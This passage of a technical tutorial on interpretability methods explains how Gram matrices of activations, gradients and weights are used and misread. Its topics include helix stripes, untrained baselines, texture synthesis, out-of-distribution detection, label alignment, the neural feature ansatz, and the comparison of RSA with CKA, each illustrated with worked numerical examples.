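Even if we knew that training had produced a pattern, we couldn't be sure which features it reflected. In the six-position example, scaling the cosine-only vectors to length one leaves only their signs, which are positive at positions 0, 1 and 5 and negative at the others. An on/off feature active at positions 0, 1 and 5 becomes ½ or −½ after centring, with the same signs, so the two features give identical images once scaled. In a real layer, other features contribute to each vector's length, so scaling usually removes less of the difference.

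The helix stripes have a similar ambiguity. Seven on/off features, one for each phase of a seven-residue cycle, give an entry of 1 when s − t is a multiple of seven and 0 otherwise. With θ = 2π(s − t)/7, this entry equals

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + 2 cos 3θ) / 7,

which is also the Gram matrix of a constant and three sine-cosine pairs, with periods of 7, 3.5 and about 2.33 residues. The two layers are rotations of each other, so no Gram matrix of their activations can tell them apart. Blurring the stripes does not help, because on/off features that overlap would blur them too. The stripes therefore don't show that a helix lacks separate features of the kind that SAEs look for.

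Stripes can appear even when nothing in the input is periodic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break, a count that only rises until the line ends. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and plotted the cosines between the averages. The cosines were high for nearby counts, negative for more distant ones, and positive again for still more distant ones, which produced faint stripes on both sides of the diagonal.

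They reproduced the stripes by arranging vectors in a circle so that each resembled only its neighbours, then projecting them from 150 dimensions to five. The five remaining dimensions are a constant and two sine-cosine pairs, which are too few to form a single narrow peak. With equal weights, the cosine similarity between two vectors falls from 1 to −0.25 a little over a quarter of the way round the circle, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. So stripes may only show that a layer has compressed many ordered values into a few dimensions.

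The fading similarity along the helices also has at least two explanations. The activations might be the sum of a helix pattern and a separate component for position, or the directions that carry the helix pattern might slowly rotate along the protein. We could estimate a position component by averaging the activations at each position over many unrelated proteins. If the fading remained after we subtracted this average, rotation would become more likely.

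### Controls that separate the explanations

An untrained baseline tests whether a pattern depends on training. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, made these images for small transformers in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. They measured how often a position had a higher cosine similarity with the nearer of two earlier positions. In the final layer, untrained networks averaged at least 0.99 on each of four tasks, and trained networks averaged between 0.76 and 0.85. The bright band around the diagonal was therefore already there before training, and training weakened it.

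The band comes from averaging. If each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, and the vectors being averaged are perpendicular and equally long, then the outputs at an earlier position s and a later position t have a cosine of √(s/t). This is 0.95 for positions 9 and 10 but only 0.5 for positions 9 and 36. ESM-C also attends to later positions, so the formula does not apply to it directly, but its fading similarity still needs to be compared with that of an untrained ESM-C before anyone treats it as learned.

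Training on reordered text tests whether a learned pattern depends on word order. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience articles in forward, backward and permuted order. In all three, the similarity between position embeddings fell weakly up to a distance of about 450 tokens, became negative and then returned to zero. Untrained embeddings did not follow this curve, so training produced it, but natural word order was not necessary.

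Shuffling the input to a trained model takes less compute, but the results are harder to interpret. *Beyond Nativeness* reports that the main axis of variation in ESM embeddings runs from familiar cellular proteins to shuffled and random sequences, so a fully shuffled protein differs from the original in more than the pattern under study. More selective shuffles would help. Applying the same permutation to both domains of a transporter would destroy their natural order but keep every match between them. If the offset diagonal survived unchanged, repetition alone would explain it. In long helices that wind around each other, water-avoiding residues tend to fall at regular places in the seven-residue cycle, so the stripes may already be present in the sequence. To test this, we could swap residues only with others at the same place in the cycle.

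Probes can test a named feature directly. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each residue as part of a helix, a strand or neither, and tested them on proteins unlike those in the training set. In the probe on layer 4 of ESM-2, the SAE feature that contributed most to predicting "helix" detected proline, an amino acid that often occurs at the ends of helices. A division into helices and loops in an early layer could therefore reflect particular amino acids instead of a general helix feature. To test the stripes, a probe could be trained to predict each residue's position in the seven-residue cycle in some helices, then tested on others. If it did better than a probe given only the nearby amino acids, that would show that different helices share the same directions.

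In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced visual judgement with a score for text. They divided the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that was new. Images of the predictable part had blocks that seemed to match the events of a story, whereas codes from ordinary SAEs mostly grouped tokens by word. In 50 stories with known event boundaries, they found that the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens came from the same event. Some of this similarity may come from the method, because the predictable part is a weighted average over earlier tokens, and the averages for nearby tokens overlap. Tokens from the same event tend to be close together, so a stricter test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart.

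None of these controls shows whether the network uses a pattern. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for the character count by removing the six-dimensional subspace that contained most of it. This made prediction substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activations for one count with the average for another, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

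## Testing Gram matrices against images, labels and gradients

Researchers can check whether a Gram matrix contains enough information to rebuild an image, how closely it matches a matrix built from the correct labels, or whether the network's gradients predict it. These checks give a number or a visible result instead of an impression formed by eye, but a network can often pass them for reasons that have little to do with the feature in question.

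### Rebuilding textures from feature maps

For a single image, we can write a convolutional layer's activations as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position. Each entry of G = FFᵀ corresponds to a pair of channels and is large when both are strongly active at the same positions. G is the unit Gram matrix C of the earlier sections, with positions in place of inputs.

G discards location, because reordering the columns of F leaves every sum over positions the same. It keeps co-occurrence. Suppose that one channel responds to red and another to edges, and that each is active at two of four positions:

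| Picture | Red channel | Edge channel | G: red with red | G: edge with edge | G: red with edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges are red | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Edges are not red | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each channel has the same average in both pictures, and only the entry for the pair differs.

In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) used G to define a texture. They computed G for a photograph at several layers of VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects. Then they repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image to reduce the squared differences between its Gram matrices and those of the photograph. When they matched all layers up to the fourth of the five pooling layers, the new textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Matching the lowest layer alone gave little more than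 noise. The method sometimes failed on very regular patterns, such as brick walls.

Some information about location survives in G. One source picture had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near that corner in the synthesised versions. Gatys and colleagues found channels that were active only along the borders of the picture, so a channel can carry information about position even though G does not record where channels are active. G also contains information about objects. A linear classifier given only G from the last pooling layer included the right object among its top five guesses for 87.7% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

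The same researchers then developed style transfer, which generates a picture that matches the activations of a photograph, positions included, and the Gram matrices of a painting. It worked so well that many people took G to be a representation of style, without an account of why it should be. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, supplied one. Let fₖ be the column of F at position k in the generated picture, and sₖ the corresponding column for the painting. If we expand the squared difference between the two Gram matrices, we get

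Σ (fₖ · fₘ)² + Σ (sₖ · sₘ)² − 2 Σ (fₖ · sₘ)²,

where each sum runs over all pairs of positions k and m. Up to a constant, this is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of samples are, with the similarity of two samples x and y given by the quadratic kernel (x · y)². The samples here are the positions. Matching G therefore means giving the two pictures the same distribution of activation vectors, as far as the quadratic kernel can detect.

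The quadratic kernel detects only averages of products of two channels. It also cannot distinguish a set of activations from its negative, as *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out, because its value stays the same when an activation vector changes sign. This is not a problem after a ReLU, which leaves no negative activations. But the method performs much worse on VGG with batch normalisation, which shifts each channel to a mean of zero, and the paper suggests that the sign problem is a major reason.

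Li and colleagues also replaced the quadratic kernel with a linear one, which matches only the average of each channel and so cannot distinguish the two pictures in the table. The results were still comparable in quality, although matching the higher layers produced thicker strokes. Gatys and colleagues had already obtained interesting textures by matching 1,024 channel averages, compared with about 852,000 numbers in their full model. Convincing style transfer is therefore poor evidence that it matters which channels are active together.

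### Textures from random filters

In 2015, Gatys and colleagues gave VGG-19 random weights as a control, found that texture synthesis failed, and concluded that learned filters were crucial. Two of them later helped to overturn that conclusion, working with Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) used a single untrained convolutional layer. The best version had 1,024 random filters in eight sizes, from 3 to 55 pixels across. Its textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG and sometimes looked better, particularly for walls and grids.

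Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also took ten patches from each of ten textures and measured the distances between the patches' Gram matrices. The random layers separated patches of the same texture from patches of different textures about as well as VGG did, whereas raw pixels did not separate them at all. They suspected that the earlier failure occurred because the optimiser had stopped too soon, so they multiplied the loss by ten million to prevent this.

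The random layer's samples varied less, and in some deeper random networks the procedure reproduced the original picture exactly. A side-by-side comparison with the original would not expose this weakness, because a person could not tell an exact copy from the original.

Even so, the experiment removes most of the support that synthesis gave to claims about learned features. If random filters also produce good textures, good textures are about as likely whether or not the network has learned anything about texture. Synthesis does show that G, computed from enough varied filters, retains most of what people notice in a texture. The object classifier is better evidence of learning, since a random network would be unlikely to reach 87.7%, but finding out how much of that figure is due to training would require a run with random weights.

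### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns one of its classes to any picture, including pictures that belong to none of them. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used G to detect such pictures. For every class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of each entry of G among the training pictures that the network assigned to that class. If the network classifies a new picture as a dog, the detector measures how far the picture's entries fall outside the range for dogs, as a fraction of the nearest limit. It adds up these deviations within each layer, divides by the layer's average deviation on held-out familiar pictures, and sums over layers. A picture counts as unfamiliar if its total exceeds that of 95% of familiar test pictures.

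Sastry and Oore also computed versions of G by raising the activations to a power of up to ten, taking inner products, and then taking the corresponding root. These versions emphasise the strongest activations and detected unfamiliar pictures better than the ordinary G.

Unlike most of its competitors, the detector needs no examples of unfamiliar pictures. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it flagged 97.6% of pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, while a baseline that relied on the network's confidence flagged 50.5%. Across 24 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set, it beat the earlier methods in 15 and matched the best of them in six. However, it performed poorly when the unfamiliar pictures came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

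That failure suggests that the detector responds more to visual domain than to meaning. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such methods, calls unfamiliar inputs "near" if only their meaning differs from the training data and "far" if they also come from an obviously different visual domain. For a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, house numbers are far and CIFAR-100 is near. Sastry and Oore also found that the lower layers, which one would expect to represent textures and edges more than objects, were the most useful for detection. They obtained their published results from the row sums of G, because using the individual entries changed the results by less than 0.5%. In the ordinary G, a row sum measures how one channel varies with the total activity of all channels, so the detector needs little information about which pairs of channels are active together.

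The method can therefore work well without anyone learning which features the network has. It is one of many approaches to a problem that is still open. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (January 2026) compared 22 detectors that work on already trained networks, using 3.1 million pictures from an industrial sorting machine. They concluded that reliable detection was unsolved even for inputs very unlike the training data.

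### Alignment with the labels

Labels provide a more direct comparison, because they state what the network was supposed to distinguish. Suppose that the vector y holds 1 for each input in one class and −1 for each input in the other. The table yyᵀ then has 1 for every pair in the same class and −1 for every other pair. Label alignment is the cosine between this table and the network's Gram matrix K, after centring both:

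A = ỹᵀKỹ / (‖K_c‖ ‖ỹ‖²).

Here ỹ is the centred label vector, K_c is the centred Gram matrix, and ‖K_c‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Replacing yyᵀ with a second network's Gram matrix turns the score into CKA.

The red and blue squares and circles of the first section give a simple case. Their activations were (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) and (−2, 0). Suppose that training on colour changes them to (1, 1) for both red pictures and (−1, −1) for both blue ones:

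| Labels | Alignment before | Alignment after |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 0.71 | 1 |
| Square or circle | 0.71 | 0 |
| Red square and blue circle, or the other two | 0 | 0 |

Alignment with colour rises because the layer has stopped representing shape. A probe for colour would not detect this change, because colour was perfectly readable from the start. This is one reason to use alignment.

The table can separate colour from shape only because all four combinations occur. If every square were red and every circle blue, the two label vectors would be identical. A layer that represented only colour and one that represented only shape would then both have an alignment of 1. A high score means that the activations group inputs by class. It does not identify the property that separates the classes, which could be a shortcut such as the background.

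A related measure rises even when the classes have no property in common. Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the variation in the labels a linear regression on a layer's activations could explain. They analysed this using the product yᵀKy, which is the numerator of label alignment when the labels are centred. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer explained about 45% of the variation. When they trained with all the labels shuffled, it still explained about 25%, because the network had separated the training classes by memorising pictures. Its accuracy was about 70% on the training pictures but no better than guessing on new ones.

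The measure can also rise for labels that training never used. Cha and colleagues compared BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, with a randomly initialised copy. On four tasks, including judging sentiment and tagging parts of speech, the trained model's activations explained more of the label variation at every layer. The gap was smallest for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

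### Gram matrices of gradients

Much of the work on label alignment uses the tangent kernel, introduced in the first section, which compares the network's gradients for two inputs instead of its activations. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, under a standard way of scaling the weights, this kernel stays fixed during training. If its alignment with the labels rises, the network has left that regime and its gradients have changed in a way related to the task. Theorists therefore interpret the rise as feature learning.

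Alignment with the labels also matters because it lets a layer move the network's outputs towards them efficiently. If we freeze every layer except layer l and take a small gradient step while the network is still guessing, the outputs on the training inputs change by approximately ηK_lỹ, where η is the step size and K_l is the layer's tangent kernel. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, show that, for a given trace of K_l, this change is largest when K_l is proportional to ỹỹᵀ. The argument strictly covers only the start of training, and they extend it to the rest as a hypothesis.

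They measured the alignment of each layer in fully connected networks with ten layers of 256 units. On both MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, alignment increased mostly in the first few passes through the data. In some middle layers, it rose sharply and ended well above its level in the first and last layers.

The position of the peak depends at least partly on depth and architecture, whatever the features are, so a peak in the middle layers does not by itself show that those layers learn the most important features. Lou and colleagues predicted the position from the properties of random, untrained networks. As signals pass forward through random layers, the activations for different inputs become less distinct, and the same happens to gradients as they pass backward. The two effects balance at a layer whose index grows as L^(3/5), where L is the number of layers, so making a network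 ten times deeper should move the peak to an index about four times as high. Results from networks of various depths closely matched the prediction. In other architectures the peak was elsewhere, and in ResNet-18 it was very near the last layer.

The tangent kernel also mixes two things that a claim about representations should keep apart. For a layer that computes z = Wh from its input activations h, the gradient of the output f with respect to W is (∇_z f)hᵀ. For two inputs, the inner product of these gradients is

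(∇_z f · ∇_z f′)(h · h′),

with primes marking the second input. The second factor is the ordinary Gram matrix entry for the activations that enter the layer. The first factor compares how the rest of the network responds to changes in the layer's output. In the first layer, h holds the pixels, which training cannot change, so any rise in that layer's alignment comes entirely from the gradients. A rise in tangent-kernel alignment therefore does not establish that the activations have become more aligned with the labels.

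The pattern across layers can look different for activations. In four-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, Cha and colleagues found that the share of label variation explained by the activations grew with depth and was highest in the last layer. This is compatible with the peak in the middle because the measures capture different things and the networks also differed.

### The Gram matrix of the weights

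The weights of a layer z = Wh also have a Gram matrix, WᵀW, with one row and one column for each unit that feeds into the layer. Its entry for units i and j is large when the two units affect z in similar ways, and its diagonal entry for unit i is the sum of the squared weights on that unit. If each row of X holds h for one input, the input Gram matrix of the layer's outputs, before any nonlinearity, is XWᵀWXᵀ. WᵀW therefore determines which differences between inputs the layer amplifies and which it suppresses.

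As evidence of learning, WᵀW has an advantage over the matrices discussed so far because it is computed from the weights alone. A repeated protein domain or a striped picture therefore cannot directly produce a pattern in it. In a wide layer with ordinary random weights, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the untrained baseline has almost no structure.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula for what WᵀW becomes. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) states that

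WᵀW ∝ average of (∇_h f)(∇_h f)ᵀ over the training inputs.

The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, which is large for units whose small changes would alter the output most. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. The first layer was initialised near zero, and the initial weights were subtracted before computing the Gram matrix, to reduce the influence of the starting weights.

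In the first layer of a fully connected network, each diagonal entry of WᵀW corresponds to one pixel, so the diagonal can be viewed as an image. For a network trained to detect glasses, this image showed a pair of glasses. Another network learned to distinguish trucks from planes in pictures where the colour of a small star in the corner indicated the class, and its diagonal showed the star and little else.

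The most informative case was a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, where the diagonal highlighted the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the network relied on them by giving every face in the test set the same person's lips, which lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eye region, as marked out by the gradient matrix, lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. These results confirmed that the network relied on the eye region, but the diagonal cannot show whether it used eye make-up, the shape of the eyes or something else around them.

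### Deriving the change in the weights

The ansatz began as an observation. Cha and colleagues start from the chain rule instead. Let L be the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single input, since z = Wh,

∇_h L = Wᵀ∇_z L and ∇_W L = (∇_z L)hᵀ.

Multiplying the second equation by Wᵀ on the left and substituting the first gives

Wᵀ∇_W L = (∇_h L)hᵀ.

They call this the Feature Learning Equation. The left side contains the change that gradient descent makes to the weights, and the right side contains the change that would reduce the loss if we could adjust the activations directly. A step of size γ replaces W with W − γ∇_W L, so WᵀW changes by

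−γ[(∇_h L)hᵀ + h(∇_h L)ᵀ]

plus a term proportional to γ². Now imagine moving the activations themselves, from h to h − γ∇_h L. Expanding the product shows that hhᵀ changes by the same amount, again apart from a term in γ². To first order, WᵀW accumulates the changes that gradient descent would make to the products of the layer's inputs.

For example, let h = (1, 0), let W be the single row (1, 1), and let the loss be ½(z − 3)². Then z = 1 and ∇_z L = −2, so ∇_h L = (−2, −2) and ∇_W L = (−2, 0). After a gradient step with γ = 0.1, the weights are (1.2, 1). The diagonal of WᵀW changes from (1, 1) to (1.44, 1), and its off-diagonal entries change from 1 to 1.2. The formula gives increases of 0.4 and 0 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it. The remaining 0.04 in the first entry comes from the γ² term. The second unit's diagonal entry does not grow because that unit was inactive, even though the output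 is equally sensitive to both units.

Cha and colleagues then tested how much of a network's training is reflected in WᵀW. Part of a weight update can leave WᵀW unchanged, for instance by rotating the layer's outputs. They removed this part from every gradient step and trained three-layer networks with the rest. These networks matched or beat the accuracy of ordinarily trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, and fell slightly behind on CIFAR-100. The discarded part was evidently unnecessary for accuracy in these small networks. But WᵀW does not fully describe what they learned, because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the network's function still depends on W itself.

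In a two-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the final WᵀW, compared with 0.71 for the gradient matrix of the ansatz. This comparison favours the new formula almost by construction, because the accumulated changes are nearly the steps by which WᵀW reached its final value. The high correlation therefore mainly confirms that the terms in γ² are small. Predicting WᵀW from the finished network alone, as the ansatz does, is harder.

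### Where the ansatz fails

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, had already used the same product of gradients and activations to explain where trained weights come to rest. Their theorem assumes weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights towards zero. When training has converged, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the gradient of the loss, which gives

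WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (∇_h ℓ)hᵀ,

where ℓ is the loss on one training input. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally agreed with WᵀW better than the ansatz did. It has limits of its own. It does not apply without weight decay, and for most of training its correlation with WᵀW was low before rising sharply near the end.

The ansatz needs an adjustment for depth even in linear networks. In a network of L linear layers, the gradient matrix at the first layer depends on the product of all the layers' weights. Weight decay tends to spread that product evenly across the layers, so the first layer's WᵀW approaches the gradient matrix raised to the power 1/L. Strict proportionality therefore fails when L is greater than 1, unless the gradient matrix's nonzero eigenvalues are all equal.

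Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a task on which no power of the gradient matrix matches WᵀW. The network receives four numbers and must compute 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and about one in 100,000 is drawn from a wider range of values. At the common input, only small changes to x₁ or x₂ alter the output, so the gradient matrix is concentrated on those two inputs. The weights are concentrated on x₃ and x₄, because x₃x₄ has a coefficient 50 times as large and the network must still fit the rare inputs. The cosine between the gradient matrix and WᵀW was below 0.068, while the formula from the theorem reached 0.994.

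This network computes both products, but someone who inspected only the gradient matrix would conclude that it had learned to use x₁ and x₂, and from WᵀW alone they would name x₃ and x₄. The gradient matrix describes what affects the network's output on typical inputs, whereas WᵀW shows where the network needs large weights, even if the inputs that require them are extremely rare.

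## Comparing two Gram matrices with RSA and centred kernel alignment

Researchers can measure label alignment only for features they have already named. To compare representations without choosing features first, they compare a network's Gram matrix with that of a second network or a brain. Neuroscientists usually do this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), and machine learning researchers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The two methods are almost the same calculation, and both give the most weight to whatever changes the activations most. Two networks can therefore score close to 1 even if only one of them represents a certain feature, and can score low even if they represent the same features.

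### Comparing dissimilarities instead of neurons

Individual brains have different numbers of neurons, so no one can pair up all the neurons of two brains, let alone pair neurons with the units of a network. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini avoided the problem by comparing each response only with other responses from the same system.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the usual RSA procedure. The experimenter records both systems' responses to the same stimuli and computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli in each system, often one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. The score is the correlation between the two tables of dissimilarities. Many researchers use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities. To test whether the score could be due to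 chance, the experimenter shuffles the stimulus labels of one table many times and recomputes the score each time.

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used RSA to compare a region involved in recognising objects across two species. Monkeys and people saw the same 92 pictures. The monkey data came from 674 single neurons in two animals, and the human data came from brain scans of four people, with 316 small blocks of tissue in each. The monkey and human dissimilarities had a correlation of 0.49 across the 4,186 pairs of pictures. In both species, the responses formed separate clusters for animate and inanimate objects, with smaller clusters for faces and bodies. These categories did not account for the whole correlation, which was 0.51 among animate objects alone and 0.20 among inanimate ones.

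The same study shows that such a correlation does not identify the features that produce it. Within the human brain, dissimilarities in the object region had a correlation of 0.38 with those in early visual cortex. Yet the division between animate and inanimate objects, which dominated the object region, was barely present in early visual cortex. Pairs that crossed the division were more dissimilar than other pairs by 36 percentile points in the object region and by 5 in early visual cortex. Kriegeskorte and colleagues attribute the correlation to visual similarities, such as shape, that both regions reflect. They had to analyse the pairs within and between categories separately to reach this conclusion.

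### From pairs of inputs to pairs of units

Let X and Y be the centred representation matrices of two networks for the same n inputs, with Gram matrices K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes RSA and CKA as two ways of comparing these Gram matrices. The sum of the products of their corresponding entries is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

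Kornblith and colleagues point out that this total is also a comparison between units. If xⱼ is the column of X for unit j, and yₖ is the column of Y for unit k, then

Σ K_X(i, m) K_Y(i, m) = Σ (xⱼ · yₖ)²,

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and m, and the right-hand sum over all pairs of units j and k. To see why, write out the square on the right:

(xⱼ · yₖ)² = Σ XᵢⱼYᵢₖXₘⱼYₘₖ, summed over i and m.

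Summing XᵢⱼXₘⱼ over all units j gives K_X(i, m), and summing YᵢₖYₘₖ over all units k gives K_Y(i, m). Both sides equal ‖XᵀY‖², the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY.

The sum includes every pair of units, one from each network, so there is no need to decide which unit of one corresponds to which unit of the other. The identity also reduces computation when there are fewer units than inputs, because it avoids computing the two n-by-n Gram matrices.

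The total grows with the size of the activations. Dividing by the value that each network obtains when compared with itself removes this effect:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It cannot be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares. It is 0 when every unit of X is uncorrelated with every unit of Y, and 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional.

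### Centring and other kernels

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, introduced the centred score for a different purpose, to choose a similarity function for a learning algorithm. An earlier version of the score omitted the centring. One of their examples amounts to a layer with two units, one equal to the label (1 or −1) and another that is always 1. If the labels are evenly balanced, the uncentred alignment between this layer and the labels is only 0.71, although the layer separates the classes perfectly. Centring removes the constant unit and raises the alignment to 1. They also measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy for various similarity functions on five datasets. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without. On the other four, centring improved it by at most 0.1.

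We can replace the inner product with another kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two activation vectors and is itself an inner product in some other space. If K and L hold the kernel's values for the two networks, and H is the centring matrix, then

CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) tr(LHLH)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Kornblith and colleagues tried the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the vectors. It distinguishes between small distances but treats all large ones as nearly the same. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance, and in most of their experiments the results resembled those of the ordinary linear version.

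Centring is also the main difference between CKA and RSA. The squared distance is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The first term is constant along each row of the distance table and the second along each column, so centring the table removes both and leaves −2 times the centred Gram matrix. The factor of −2 cancels in the cosine. Linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared distances, centred tables and a cosine in place of a correlation, as Williams (2025) concludes in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*.

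Most RSA studies leave out the centring, which changes the score that unrelated representations receive, so a threshold chosen for one version of the score can't be used for another. Suppose two networks have one unit each, and that the first responds to three inputs with 1, −1 and 0 and the second with 1, 1 and −2. The two units are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between responses are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity between these two sets of distances is 1/3, which Williams gives as the lowest possible value for three points in a plane, and their correlation is −1.

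### Two features, three networks

CKA stays the same if we add a constant to a unit, multiply all activations by the same positive number, or rotate the activations, which includes reordering the units. It changes if we rescale only one unit, and this greatly affects what the score implies about features.

Suppose features a and b each take the values 1 and −1, and four inputs cover all the combinations. Network X has one unit equal to 3a and another equal to b. Network Y has a single unit equal to a. Network Z has one unit equal to a and another equal to 3b.

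| a | b | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | (1, 3) |
| 1 | −1 | (3, −1) | 1 | (1, −3) |
| −1 | 1 | (−3, 1) | −1 | (−1, 3) |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | −1 | (−1, −3) |

As columns of four numbers, a and b each have a squared length of 4, and their inner product is zero. The inner products between the units of X and the unit of Y are therefore 12 and 0, which makes the numerator of CKA 144. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 36 and 4, so its norm is √(36² + 4²) = 4√82. The norm of YᵀY is 4. This gives

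CKA(X, Y) = 144 / (4√82 × 4) = 9/√82 ≈ 0.99.

For X and Z, the inner product of 3a with a is 12, that of b with 3b is also 12, and the other two are zero. The numerator is 12² + 12² = 288. ZᵀZ has the same norm as XᵀX, so

CKA(X, Z) = 288 / (4√82)² = 18/82 ≈ 0.22.

A linear probe can decode both features perfectly from X and from Z, but it cannot decode b from Y at all. Using CKA as a measure of shared features would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about both pairs.

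Switching to RSA does not solve the problem. In X, the squared distance is 36 between inputs that differ only in a, 4 between inputs that differ only in b, and 40 between inputs that differ in both. In Z, the 36 and the 4 change places. All three scores put Y closer to X than Z is:

| Score | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| RSA, correlation of squared distances | 0.99 | −0.32 |
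| RSA, rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The rank correlation gives the smallest gap because it ignores how much larger 36 is than 4.

### Why high-variance directions dominate

Eigenvalues show where the weighting comes from. Let K_X have eigenvalues λᵢ and unit-length eigenvectors uᵢ, and let K_Y have eigenvalues μⱼ and eigenvectors vⱼ. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the inputs, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance of the activations along the corresponding principal component. Since K_X is the sum of the matrices λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and K_Y has the same form,

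CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

CKA weights the overlap between two patterns by the product of their eigenvalues. In X, the pattern for a has an eigenvalue of 36 and the pattern for b has an eigenvalue of 4, so b accounts for 10% of the variance. But the denominator contains squared eigenvalues, and 4² is only 1.2% of 36² + 4², so a network without b can still score 0.99.

Many weak features together can have little effect on CKA. Suppose a layer represents one feature at strength 3 and twenty others at strength 1, all uncorrelated. The twenty weak features make up 69% of the variance, but a network that represents only the strong feature would still have a CKA of 9/√(81 + 20), or about 0.90, with this layer.

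Real networks also share mainly their largest components. Kornblith and colleagues took two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the Gram matrix of the other. If the networks shared a pattern, the result would point in the same direction and have a similar length. This held for the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues but not for most of the rest. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

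### Matching the layers of separately trained networks

CKA became standard largely because of a test that Kornblith and colleagues devised. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer architecture on CIFAR-10, each from different random initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another, and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. They excluded the output layer, leaving nine layers, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

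| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, three settings of σ | 80.6% to 99.3% |
| Linear regression from one layer to the other | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalisation | 22.2% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), five versions | 1.4% to 15.1% |

CCA finds the pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate most strongly. Most versions of it did no better than guessing. CKA succeeded only with its normalisation, because without it a layer with large activations gets high scores against every other layer.

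The advantage was specific to these networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the 12 sublayers of ten transformers trained to translate English into German, and this time every measure did far better than chance. On activations taken at the end of each sublayer, linear CKA found 73.6% of the matches, one version of CCA found 95.2%, and CKA with an RBF kernel found the most, 98.1%.

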